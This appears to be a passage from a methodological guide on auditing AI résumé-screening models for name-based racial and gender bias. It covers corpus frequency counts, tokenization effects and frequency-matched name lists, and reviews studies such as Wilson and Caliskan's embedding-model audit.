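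The software's mistakes vary by name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. The models identified 20 to 40 percent fewer of these names than of popular American first names. The test sentences were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary text should be easier. Even if the software missed 40 percent of the people, the count would be too low by a factor of only 1.7. False positives distort the count more when few matches are people. If the software mistook 1 percent of mentions of the country Kenya for a person, the estimate for the first name Kenya would rise by half. A human reader is safer for a sample of a few hundred matches.

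Another remedy is to count how often the first name appears with each of 20 or more surnames and take the median of the log counts, so that one celebrity has little influence. The surnames should include those that people with the name have, such as Khan for Mohammad. This works well for comparing first names, but the designer should still look up each full name that will appear on a résumé. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) cites evidence that models treat the names of prominent people differently, and a model may associate a résumé from John Williams with the composer.

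Searching for a name in résumé-like contexts seems the most relevant method, but it is hard to do well. Infini-gram can count how often "Kenya" and "work experience" occur within 100 tokens of each other. When either string has more than 50,000 matches, the tool examines only a random subset of documents, and the estimate can be zero even though the two strings occur together. Users can raise the limit to 500,000, but that is still less than 0.2 percent of the matches for May. Exact phrases such as "my name is Kenya" avoid the sampling but produce small counts that reflect only one way of introducing a person.

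The easiest remedy is to exclude ambiguous names by hand before counting. Plenty of first names are not also months, countries, common surnames or everyday words, so a designer rarely needs May or Kenya. The ratio in the last column of the table helps find names that a reader might overlook, such as Lawanda. It also flags names like Mohammad, which need different surnames but don't need to be excluded. For most audits, it would be enough to exclude the ambiguous names and check the rest with full-name counts. Sampling matches is worth the effort when a group has too few names to lose any.

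### When the training text is secret

Even a perfect count describes only the corpus, and the model may have learned from different text. Soldaini and colleagues note that the companies behind leading commercial models disclose little or nothing about their training data, often not even its size. Dolma is a reasonable proxy to the extent that those companies also rely on large web crawls, but each company decides what text to remove and what to repeat.

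*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model whose developers do disclose its data, shows how much these decisions can change a corpus. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion, less than 4 percent, after removing spam, text in other languages and duplicates. Exact copies made up two-thirds of the documents that passed the earlier filters. A name that appears in one widely copied news story could therefore be frequent in a raw crawl but rare in the training text.

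The developers then chose how much of each source to use. They repeated mathematical web pages about 4.5 times but used only about two-thirds of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A better measure of exposure would weight each source accordingly:

exposure = sum over sources of (count in the source × number of times training uses the source)

A name that occurs 1,000 times in the mathematical pages contributes about 4,500 occurrences to training, while one that occurs 1,000 times in the encyclopedic text contributes about 680. Nobody outside the company can calculate these figures for a model whose sources and sampling weights are secret.

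Filters for personal information may especially affect résumés. When preparing academic PDFs, the Olmo 3 developers removed documents that linked a person to an employer or school, unless the type of document was meant for the public. A model could therefore have seen a name many times but seldom on a résumé. After the main stage of 5.9 trillion tokens, training continues with about 100 billion tokens of selected text and exercises, then long documents, then examples of how to respond to users. These later stages come last and may have more influence than their small size suggests.

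A designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by auditing an open model alongside the commercial one. Infini-gram's index for OLMo 2 covers the text the model was trained on, although a simple count gives every stage of training the same weight. If name frequency doesn't affect OLMo 2's decisions, that is some evidence that it doesn't affect the commercial model's either, but the two may still respond differently.

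### Do the rankings agree?

Without the model's actual training text, the best check is to count the same names in several corpora that differ in date and filtering and overlap as little as possible. DCLM-baseline makes up about 95 percent of the main OLMo 2 training mix, so agreement between their counts would prove almost nothing. Comparing Dolma 1.7, the Pile and a 2025 crawl would be more informative, though even these share some text.

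The designer divides the counts in each corpus by its number of words, takes logarithms and calculates the rank correlation between the corpora for only the names under consideration. Including thousands of other names would inflate the correlation, because Sarah is more frequent than Latisha in any corpus. The designer needs to know whether the corpora give the same order for names that are close in frequency.

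A high rank correlation within each list doesn't show that the two lists match in every corpus. Suppose the lists are equally frequent in Dolma, but in the Pile every White name is twice as frequent and the Black names are unchanged. The order within each list stays the same, so both rank correlations equal 1, but the lists no longer match. The designer should also compare the two lists' average log frequency in each corpus. If the difference is close to zero in every corpus, the match probably doesn't depend on the choice of proxy. If it is close to zero only in Dolma, the designer should replace the names whose frequencies change most between corpora.

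## Model internals: what frequency and tokenization do to a name

Two equally common names can still reach a language model in different forms. Before the model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei give the example of Emily, which a tokenizer may keep whole, and Emilee, which it may split into "Emi" and "lee."

The model starts its processing from a learned vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. If a name has its own token, the model uses that token's vector only for that string. For Emilee, the model has to combine the vectors for "Emi" and "lee," which also appear in other words. If models judge applicants with split names differently, matching names on frequency alone could still leave the lists unequal.

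### How a name gets its own token

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often, joins them into a new piece and repeats. Suppose a tiny sample contains "lee" 20 times, "emily" 8 times and "emilee" twice:

| Step | Pieces joined | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
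| 1 | l + e | 22 | le |
| 2 | le + e | 22 | lee |
| 3 | e + m | 10 | em |
| 4 | em + i | 10 | emi |
| 5 | emi + l | 8 | emil |
| 6 | emil + y | 8 | emily |
| 7 | emi + lee | 2 | emilee |

If the vocabulary has room for six new pieces, "emily" is one token and "emilee" is two. With room for seven, both are single tokens. Real vocabularies are much larger (GPT-2's has about 50,000 tokens), but their size is also arbitrary, so a tokenizer can keep one name whole and split another that is almost equally frequent. Other tokenizers choose pieces by different rules but also tend to keep frequent strings whole.

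The cutoff lets researchers measure the effect of a string having its own token. Strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary are similar in frequency, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to the token itself. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison and found that having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million. The study measured how likely a model is to produce a string, not how it judges a person with that name. The effect was also smaller in the larger models, and the models that screen résumés are larger still.

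### Early evidence on rare names

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied 3,757 first names in four early language models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet). They assigned each name to the racial group most common among its bearers in Tzioumis's mortgage data, then counted how often the name appeared in each model's training text or the closest available copy. The table shows the counts for Wikipedia, which supplied most of BERT's training text.

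| Group | Names | Median count in Wikipedia | Single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 32 | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 263 | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 1,621 | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 156 | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 37 | 1,566 | 8.1% |

Women's names were rarer than men's, and non-White names were rarer than White names of the same gender. The groups rank in the same order in both columns, as expected if frequency determines which names get a token. The Black lists are very short because few names have more Black than White bearers among mortgage applicants, so the 32 Black men's names are poor evidence that Black men's names in general are almost as frequent as White men's.

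Wolfe and Caliskan then looked for three effects of frequency inside the models. The first was an effect on self-similarity, which measures how similar a name's vectors are across different sentences. As a model processes a sentence, it updates each token's vector layer by layer, using the words around it. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor and substituted each of the other names in turn. For each name, they averaged the cosine similarity between its vectors over every pair of sentences. A value near 1 means the vector is nearly the same in every sentence.

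Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models. The rank correlation between frequency and self-similarity ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer. This suggests that a model's representation of a rare name depends less on the surrounding text. A rare name on a résumé might then carry associations that the applicant's qualifications do little to change, although nobody tested that here.

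Some of this correlation may come from splitting names into several tokens. When a name had more than one token, Wolfe and Caliskan joined the tokens' vectors end to end. The second piece of a split name always follows the same first piece, so part of its context never changes. In GPT-2's last layer, average self-similarity was 0.97 for split names and 0.81 for whole names. That layer mainly represents a prediction of the next token, and after the first piece of a split name, the next token is always the same. High self-similarity in that layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned less about the name.

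The second measure was similarity to the initial representation, which compares a name's vectors in a later layer with its starting vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan reported that the vectors of rarer names changed more, with correlations of up to 0.702 between frequency and similarity. They concluded that the models overfit rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared during training.

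That result was wrong. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported that their code had transposed the vectors before computing the similarity. After fixing the bug, they found no significant correlation. The error did not affect the self-similarity results, but the claim of overfitting depended on both measures. Later papers that cite the 0.702 figure or the overfitting claim therefore rely on an invalid finding.

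The third measure was racial bias, which they defined as how much closer a name's vector is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones:

score = (average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the similarities to all these words

Among minority names in BERT, the score had a correlation of 0.492 with frequency when each list had 25 words, so rarer names were more strongly associated with unpleasant words. With 8 words in each list, the correlation was −0.021. In the other three models, the two tests gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.23. Because the link depends so much on the choice of words, it is weak evidence that rarity makes a model associate a name with unpleasant words.

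In BERT, however, the more frequent a woman's name was, the more strongly the model associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.553). A designer therefore can't assume that rare names are always at a disadvantage. A common name may carry a stereotype more strongly because it appears in more stereotyped sentences in the training data.

### Separating token count from race and gender

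Tokenizers usually split Black women's names but keep White men's names whole, so a difference in how a model treats them could come from the race and gender associated with the names or from their tokenization. An and Rudinger tried to separate the two. They sorted names from Rosenman and colleagues' voter dictionary by race, gender and number of tokens (one, two or three) and took up to 30 names for each combination, 686 in all.

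The researchers tested the names on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, whose correct answers should not depend on anyone's name. They generated millions of wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose each one. For example, when the person in the question was called Nichelle, BERT chose a wrong answer containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases, or about 3.4 percent. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 error rates.

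Two groups of names were compared by averaging three randomly chosen profiles from each group and assigning every name to the group with the nearer average. If the model treated the groups alike, about half of the assignments would be correct. In BERT, almost all were correct, both for single-token names of Black and White women, which differ in race but not in token count or gender, and for single-token and three-token names of Black women. One exception was that the method couldn't distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. The pattern was the same but weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

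An and Rudinger conclude that demographic association and token count each affect the model's behavior when the other is held constant. The accuracy figures show that the groups' profiles differ, not that one group's are worse, and even a small difference can produce perfect accuracy if it is consistent. An and Rudinger also did not hold corpus frequency constant. Single-token names were more frequent on average, so an apparent effect of splitting a name into several tokens could be an effect of rarity. The same objection applies to race, because Black and White names with the same number of tokens may still differ in frequency.

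### Half a million names and twelve tokenizers

In a much larger study of current tokenizers, Nayeem and Rafiei checked whether each of 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter file, was a single token in the tokenizers of 12 models, some of which treated names identically. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 in all twelve. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 in Aya's, so a list balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

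To compare groups, they used 7,469 names with at least 100 bearers and a clear association with one race and gender:

| Group | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 16.7% | 2.5% |
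| Black women | 12.1% | 1.4% |

With men and women combined, 47.2 percent of White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of Black names. The odds of being a single token were 0.24 times as high for Black names as for White names. When Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for gender, length and number of bearers in a regression, the ratio rose to 0.42. If a White name has a 47.2 percent chance of being a single token, a Black name with the same gender, length and number of bearers would have a chance of about 27 percent.

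This remaining gap does not show that tokenizers disadvantage Black names that are as frequent in text as White names. The regression adjusts for the number of Florida voters with each name, but developers build tokenizers from text. If White names appear in text more often than Black names with the same number of bearers, more of them will get their own token. Adjusting for corpus frequency might shrink the gap further or remove it.

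### Do models judge split names differently?

To find out whether splitting matters beyond the tokenizer, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three models (Qwen, Llama and Ministral), and the other was split into two or three tokens. Both names belonged to the same race and gender, with 25 pairs for each of eight groups. Within a group, they chose the pairs with the lowest mismatch:

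mismatch = difference in log number of bearers + 0.25 × difference in length + 1.5 × difference in racial group share + 1.5 × difference in gender share + 0.25 if the first letters differ

Suppose two names start with the same letter, and one has 2,000 bearers while the other has 1,500. The first term is 0.29. A one-letter difference in length adds 0.25. Racial shares of 0.90 and 0.80 add 0.15, and gender shares of 0.99 and 0.97 add 0.03, for a total of 0.72. By this formula, one extra letter counts about as much as a 28 percent difference in the number of bearers.

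For the hiring task, each prompt described an applicant for a software engineering internship with strong, middling or weak qualifications, and ended with an unfinished sentence asking for one adjective to describe the applicant. Nayeem and Rafiei took the model's state at a middle layer, before it answered, and converted it into probabilities for a list of adjectives. Each adjective had a weight, such as 2.92 for "competent," 0.94 for "promising" and −2.50 for "unreliable." The score is the sum of each adjective's probability times its weight. If a model gave "competent" a probability of 0.10, "unreliable" 0.02 and the rest zero, the score would be 0.292 − 0.050 = 0.242.

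The study used half of the name pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half to calculate the results. Single-token names scored 0.072 higher than their multi-token partners on the hiring task, with an error range of 0.055 to 0.091. Without the weights, favorable adjectives gained 2.3 percentage points of probability relative to unfavorable ones. The score gap was positive for every race and gender, and was largest for Black names, at about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for White names.

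Most of the average comes from one model. The gap was 0.200 in Qwen but only 0.013 in Llama and 0.004 in Ministral. Moreover, it didn't survive to the end of the computation. When Nayeem and Rafiei calculated the same score from the models' output, the average hiring gap was −0.100, so the split names now had the advantage. They found a similar reversal when they extended the experiment to eight models:

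| Model | Hiring gap at the middle layer | Hiring gap at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.212 | −0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | −0.206 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.004 | −0.067 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.494 | −0.073 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.000 | −0.456 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.001 | −0.454 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.035 | −0.231 |
| Phi-4 | 0.301 | 0.012 |

The output gap was negative and statistically significant in seven of the eight models, a more consistent result than at the middle layer. An employer's software acts on the output, so these figures give no reason to think that splitting a name hurts an applicant. They may not show that it helps either, because the experiment's output was an adjective, not an interview decision.

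In another experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei altered the models' internal states. They pushed one name's vector toward favorable adjectives and the other name's vector away from them, then asked the model to choose between the two candidates. The choice shifted in the expected direction in 595 of 600 cases. Such a difference between name vectors can therefore affect a model's choice. But the researchers imposed the difference themselves, so the experiment does not show that splitting a name into tokens creates one large enough to have this effect.

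The main limit of the experiment is that Nayeem and Rafiei matched the names by number of voters, which probably left their frequencies in the training text unequal. If the same number of people have each of two names but only one name has its own token, the most likely reason is that it appears more often in writing. The gap they measured may therefore be an effect of corpus frequency. The average gap in the first half of the pairs accurately predicted the gap in the second half, which makes a fluke unlikely. However, an unmeasured difference in frequency would be present in both halves, so this result doesn't rule it out.

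### A study that found no effect of token count

Bhetwal and colleagues also looked at token count in their fill-in-the-blank experiment. When they ranked the names by how often the models chose them, popularity rose with the ranking, but the average number of tokens stayed about the same. They concluded that token count was not relevant and left it out of their regression.

This result is compatible with Nayeem and Rafiei's, despite the apparent contradiction. Bhetwal and colleagues recorded the models' final choices, while the advantage for single-token names appeared in the middle layers and mostly vanished or reversed by the output. Bhetwal and colleagues also drew all their names from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and 2010s. Few of these names are rare, so their token counts probably don't vary much, which would make an effect hard to see.

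The flat average is also weaker evidence than it looks, because popular names tend to have fewer tokens. If models favored popular names and ignored token count, the names they chose most often should have had slightly fewer tokens than the rest. The relationship between popularity and token count may be too weak to detect among these names, or a preference for popular names may be offset by a slight preference for names split into more tokens. A regression with both variables could have distinguished the two.

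The models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose whichever name came first. Randomizing the order kept this position bias from favoring particular names, but results from models with such a strong bias are doubtful evidence of how a capable model screens résumés.

### Name swaps in a search model

Some hiring software searches a database of candidates before anyone reads a résumé. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested how names affect ColBERTv2, a search model built on BERT. The model compares each token in a query with every token in a document, keeps the best match score for each query token and adds up those scores. Kong searched for experienced members of 33 professions and scored short candidate profiles that were identical except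 for the first name. The 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profiles made 55,440 comparisons.

Swapping the name changed the score by about 10 percent on average, even though no query mentioned a name. In a smaller test with five swaps of each kind, replacing a White name with a Black one, such as Emily with Lakisha, changed the score by 11.4 percent. Replacing Emily with an invented string such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7 percent, while changing the number of years or awards in the profile changed it by 1.5 percent. A large change in score after a swap between races therefore isn't enough to show that race caused it, because a meaningless string can change the score just as much.

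Kong also tested whether spelling could explain the differences between names. For each of the 60 names, he predicted its effect on the matches for the query's small words ("who," "is," "an" and the question mark) from the effects of the other 59. Race and gender explained about 11 percent of the variation, sequences of one to three letters explained 13 percent, and the two together explained 19 percent. But spelling overlaps with race and gender, and Kong did not include name frequency in the comparison, so an effect of a name's rarity could appear to be an effect of its unusual letters.

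Token count also differed by race, as BERT's tokenizer split 16 of the 18 Black names but only 8 of the 18 White ones. But adjusting for token count made little difference. The race and gender groups accounted for 35 percent of the variation between names before the adjustment and 33 percent after it. Random groups would account for about 12 percent.

In a separate set of 43,065 comparisons, Kong did control for frequency. A difference in gender significantly predicted how much swapping names changed the score, but differences in frequency and token count did not. The evidence for race was borderline. With only 30 names, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of frequency. Kong also used a nonstandard version of the scoring method and measured the size of each change, not which group benefited.

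### What to match besides frequency

No study has yet shown that token count changes a model's hiring decisions when corpus frequency is held constant. But token count is easy to check, and it is one of the few properties of a commercial model that outsiders can sometimes observe exactly. OpenAI, for example, publishes its tokenizers but not its training text. A designer should therefore match names on corpus frequency first, which will remove much of the difference in token count, and then check how much difference remains.

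Researchers need to count a name's tokens in the form used in the prompt, because many tokenizers treat "Emily," "EMILY" and "Emily" after a space as different strings. Nayeem and Rafiei found that GPT-5's tokenizer encodes 13,575 names as a single token in at least one of eight such forms, but only 6,769 in the usual form, capitalized and following a space. An and Rudinger list Nancy as one token in BERT and two in GPT-2 ("N" and "ancy"), which may depend on whether a space comes first. The safest method is to run the whole prompt through the tokenizer and count the tokens in the full name.

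Length and spelling are also worth checking, because longer names are more likely to be split into several tokens, and Kong's results suggest that letter patterns alone may predict part of a model's response. The lists should also be about equally distinctive, since a model may respond less to a weak racial signal. Matching on every property would leave very few names, so it makes sense to match closely on frequency and distinctiveness and require only similar averages for length and token count.

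If the two lists differ in token count, changing the White list is usually better. Single-token names for Black women are scarce. An and Rudinger wanted 30 for GPT-2's tokenizer and found 12. A list of only such names would also be unrepresentative. Tokenizers split many White names, but the designer should avoid unusual spellings like Emilee, which may suggest a different age or class from Emily.

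### When matching on tokens removes too much

Matching on token count can also hide a callback gap that an auditor wants to measure. Suppose a model ignores race but calls back applicants 2 percentage points less often if their names are split into multiple tokens. If 82.4 percent of Black names and 52.8 percent of White names are split, as in Nayeem and Rafiei's data, the callback gap is 2 × (0.824 − 0.528), or about 0.6 percentage points. An audit with equal token counts would find no gap. That result would correctly show that the model doesn't respond to race itself, but applicants with Black names would still get fewer callbacks.

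This mistake is called over-control, which means adjusting for a step on the path from cause to effect. Black names may be rarer in the training text because people write less about the people who have them. Tokenizers then split these names, and the model may treat split names differently. An and Rudinger point out that even if tokenization were the main cause of unequal treatment, the treatment would still be unfair, though a technical fix might be easier to find. Wolfe and Caliskan go further and regard frequency as part of what makes up race and gender in a given culture, which would make it wrong to adjust frequency away.

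Their argument applies when an audit is meant to measure the total disadvantage a group faces, but an unmatched list does not automatically measure that. If a designer picks only very distinctive Black names and the tokenizer splits all of them, the list will overstate the disadvantage of Black applicants in general, many of whom have names like Michael. The percentages in the example have a similar flaw, because they count each name once no matter how many people have it.

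To answer both questions, a designer can include whole and split names on each list and report the racial gap separately for each kind. Averaging the two gaps with the same weights for both races estimates the response to race with token count held constant. Weighting each race's callback rates by the mix of whole and split names among its actual applicants estimates the total difference. One set of applications can provide both estimates if each list has enough names of each kind.

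## Frequency-matched control groups: how matching is done and what it changed

Once designers know how often each name occurs in text, they can try to match each Black name with a White comparison name of the same gender that is about as frequent and about as distinctive.

Matching names on frequency can change an audit's conclusion. Wilson and Caliskan ran their audit once with White names several times as frequent as the Black names and once with White names that were supposed to be equally frequent, and the racial gap reversed direction between the two runs.

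### Building matched lists

Matching is an old statistical method for comparing people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. For names, it takes six steps:

1. Start with the group that has the fewest usable names, since a larger group can more easily supply partners.
2. Define a distance between two names that combines frequency and distinctiveness.
3. Set a maximum gap in frequency. For example, the more frequent name may occur at most 1.5 times as often as the other, which is a difference of 0.41 between natural logarithms.
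4. Assign partners so that as many names as possible have one and the total distance is as small as possible.
5. Drop the names that have no partner.
6. Check that the finished lists have similar averages and a similar spread.

A simple distance is

distance = difference in log count + w × difference in rating gap

where both differences ignore the sign and w sets how much distinctiveness counts. The next table applies this to two Black and two White women's names from Wilson and Caliskan's lists, with w = 0.5. The counts come from Dolma and the ratings from Elder and Hayes. The rating gap is in points here because their respondents rated names on a five-point scale.

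| Pair | Difference in log count | Difference in rating gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheena and Aileen | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sheena and Vickie | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Keisha and Aileen | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Keisha and Vickie | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Sheena and Aileen are the closest pair. A program that always takes the closest pair first would match them, leaving only Vickie for Keisha. But Vickie is 1.53 times as frequent as Keisha, which exceeds the limit, so Keisha would be dropped. A program that chooses all the pairs together would match Sheena with Vickie and Keisha with Aileen, keeping both Black names. The Hungarian method finds the best assignment without trying every combination, and standard statistical software includes it.

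Taking the closest pairs first is good enough when there are far more candidates than the study needs. Nayeem and Rafiei did this for their pairs of whole and split names. They also chose the pairs without looking at any model's responses, which is important because a designer who tries several matched lists before picking one can, even unintentionally, select for a particular result.

The rarest Black names are the least likely to have a match, so dropping unmatched names leaves names that are more common, on average, than those on the original list. A designer should report which names they dropped and describe the result as applying only to the names that remain.

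Researchers usually check balance with the standardized difference, which is the difference between the two lists' averages divided by the typical spread within a list. They often treat anything above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance. A significance test is a poor substitute because, with 20 names per list, it can miss a large difference.

### Earlier ways of pairing names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, paired names for a different purpose, which was to reduce the gender stereotypes that language software learns from text. They swapped men's and women's names in half of the documents, so every name needed a fixed partner of the other gender.

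The matching began with the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender in Social Security records. Each name was plotted on a graph by two counts, the number of people with the name who were of its main gender and the number who were of the other gender. The Hungarian method then paired men's names with women's names that were close by on the graph.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues explain why names need to be matched on both frequency and gender association. Matching only on frequency could pair Taylor, which both men and women have, with John, which is almost entirely male. Matching only on gender association could pair James with Sybil, which is far rarer. The same two problems arise in an audit of race. A White name that matches Jamal in frequency can be barely distinctive, and one that matches it in distinctiveness can be ten times as frequent.

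Their procedure matched all 5,000 names, even when the match was poor. That suits a method meant to cover as much text as possible, but in an audit it is better to drop a few names than to keep bad pairs. Their counts also measured how many people had each name, so a designer auditing a language model would have to replace them with counts of how often each name appears in text.

*Counter-GAP* (2023) adapts the method to names from 55 countries. Each name has a list of 55 frequencies, one per country, and the distance is

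distance = gap between the two lists × (12/11 − cosine similarity of the two lists)

If two names are used in the same countries in the same proportions, the similarity is 1 and the program multiplies the gap by 1/11. If they have no country in common, the similarity is 0 and the multiplier is 12/11, which is 12 times as large. The formula therefore favors a popular partner from the same country over a rare partner from another.

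An audit that aims to rule out rarity has the opposite priority and needs a firm limit on frequency. But *Counter-GAP*'s concern with origin also applies to American audits. Wilson and Caliskan's list of Black women's names includes Nisha, Asha and Chandra, which are also common Indian names, and no measure of frequency would reveal that.

### Matching or regression

The main alternative is to use whatever names are available and adjust for frequency afterward:

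score = a + b × (1 if the name is Black, 0 if White) + c × log count

Here b is meant to be the effect of the racial signal with frequency held constant. Regression keeps every name, can adjust for several properties at once, and doesn't require a search for matching names. But it assumes the effect of frequency has the same shape across the whole frequency range, even where one group has no names.

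In Wilson and Caliskan's first set of names, the rarest White woman's name is Kristine, with 918,000 occurrences, and 13 of the 20 Black women's names are rarer. A regression has no equally rare White women's names to compare with those 13, so it has to extrapolate from more frequent ones.

Suppose a model gives every name the same score regardless of race, except that names with fewer than 100,000 occurrences get 3 points less. Four of the Black women's names and none of the White ones fall below that line, so the raw gap is −0.6 points. A regression fitted to these 40 names would estimate that each unit of log count adds 0.32 points. The White names are 3.28 units higher on average, so the regression would predict a gap of −1.04 points. Because the actual gap is smaller, the regression would wrongly indicate that the model favors Black women by 0.44 points.

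Matching would leave the four rarest names without partners, and the remaining names would show no gap. That result is correct for the remaining names, but it would not measure the penalty on the four that dropped out. The designer would at least know that the data cannot be used to estimate that penalty, which the regression does not reveal.

The two methods also work well together. After matching, a regression can adjust for the differences in frequency that remain within pairs. These differences are small, so the shape of the frequency effect hardly matters.

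### Wilson and Caliskan's audit

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models. In their simulated hiring system, a job description is the search query, and the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it go to a human recruiter. They used the three open models of at least a billion parameters that scored highest on a standard document search test in April 2024. The results therefore apply to embedding models of that time, not to the chat models that now read résumés and write judgments about them.

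All three models (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) derive from Mistral 7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5, so they are better treated as closely related than as three independent cases.

The audit used 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. For each comparison, Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of the résumé. They always used the surname Williams because it is common and about equally likely to belong to a Black person (47.7 percent) or a White person (45.8 percent).

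The first names came from Elder and Hayes's database. Black men had the fewest names in it, so Wilson and Caliskan started with that group and took its 20 most distinctive names, about a third of those available. They then chose 20 names for each of the other groups by corpus frequency. Every name had a rating gap of at least 0.66 points.

The comparison had five steps:

1. They added each of 80 names (20 for each combination of race and gender) to every résumé. There are about 39,800 ways to pair a résumé with a job description from the same occupation, so 80 names give about 3.2 million comparisons.
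2. They wrote ten versions of the search instruction, such as "Given a job description, retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements," and averaged the similarity scores over all ten.
3. For each job description, they selected the top 10 percent of the résumés. The smallest occupation, teachers, had 20 résumés and so 1,600 named versions, of which 160 made the cut.
4. They used a chi-square test to check whether the selected résumés were split evenly between the groups.
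5. They repeated this for each model and occupation, which gave 27 tests.

To check that the system worked at all, they compared résumés without names. Résumés from the same occupation as the job description scored 0.0437 higher on average than the others.

A small difference can be statistically significant when the sample is large. Teachers had 52 job descriptions, and pooling their selections gives 8,320 résumés. A split of 4,250 to 4,070, about 51 percent to 49, would be significant. The test also treats the selections as independent, even though the same 20 résumés and 80 names recur throughout. A significant result therefore shows that these particular lists did unequally well, but not that any similar lists would.

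### Two sets of White names, opposite results

In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used population-proportional matching. Since there are about 5.5 White Americans for every Black American, they looked for White names about 5.5 times as frequent in Dolma as the Black men's names. They then repeated the race test with equal-frequency matching, using the same Black names and a new set of 40 White names chosen to match the Black men's names in frequency.

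| Groups compared | Tests favoring the first group | Tests favoring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black, population-proportional | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White and Black, equal frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
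| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All rows except the second use the population-proportional names. With those names, the White list won 23 of the 27 tests. With the equal-frequency names it won 6, and the Black list won 14.

The published figure of 8.6 percent looks like a small error, because 8.6 percent of 27 tests is not a whole number. Wilson and Caliskan report that the Black list was favored only with E5 and only for two occupations, teachers and miscellaneous managers, which would be at most two tests, or 7.4 percent. Correcting the figure would not affect the comparison.

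Résumé length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, 62.9 percent of the tests significantly favored the White list and 33.3 percent the Black list. The larger change from the main experiment was that many more of the significant results favored Black names. Wilson and Caliskan describe the outcome as more bias because slightly more tests were significant (96.2 percent, up from 93.7). The preference for White names in the main experiment thus depended on the rest of the résumé as well as on the list of names.

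### What each matching rule asks

Equal-frequency matching asks whether a model treats Black and White names differently when it has met them equally often. The question behind population-proportional matching is less obvious. A name's expected count in a corpus is roughly

count = people in the group × share of the group with the name × mentions per bearer

so the ratio of a White name's count to a Black name's count is

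ratio = 5.55 × (White share / Black share) × (mentions per White bearer / mentions per Black bearer)

The ratio is 5.55 only if the other two factors cancel out, most simply when both are 1. Both are 1 when the two names are equally popular within their own groups and people write about their bearers equally often. A study that follows the rule therefore tests how a model treats such a pair, for example a White name that one in a thousand White people have and a Black name that one in a thousand Black people have. A study that used equally frequent names would instead compare a fairly popular Black name with an unusual White one.

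Wilson and Caliskan overstate how well the proportional lists replicate the names that an employer would see in practice. For the names in the Boston and Chicago experiment, the ratio of White to Black bearers would be about three, not 5.5. More importantly, most Black applicants don't have distinctively Black names, so these lists don't represent applicants in general.

A designer may still want to know how applicants with distinctively Black names fare where those names are rarer. The proportional lists come closer to answering that question than the equal ones. The two results in the table come from different comparisons, so neither invalidates the other.

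### Checking the match

Wilson and Caliskan published every name with its count, so anyone can check whether the lists are balanced. The next table gives the median count for each list, the median count with the surname Williams, and the average rating gap.

| List | Median count, first name | Median count, with "Williams" | Average rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 496,841 | 427 | 1.11 |
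| Black men | 1,828,217 | 3,156 | 1.02 |
| White women, equal frequency | 1,831,640 | 1,827 | 1.07 |
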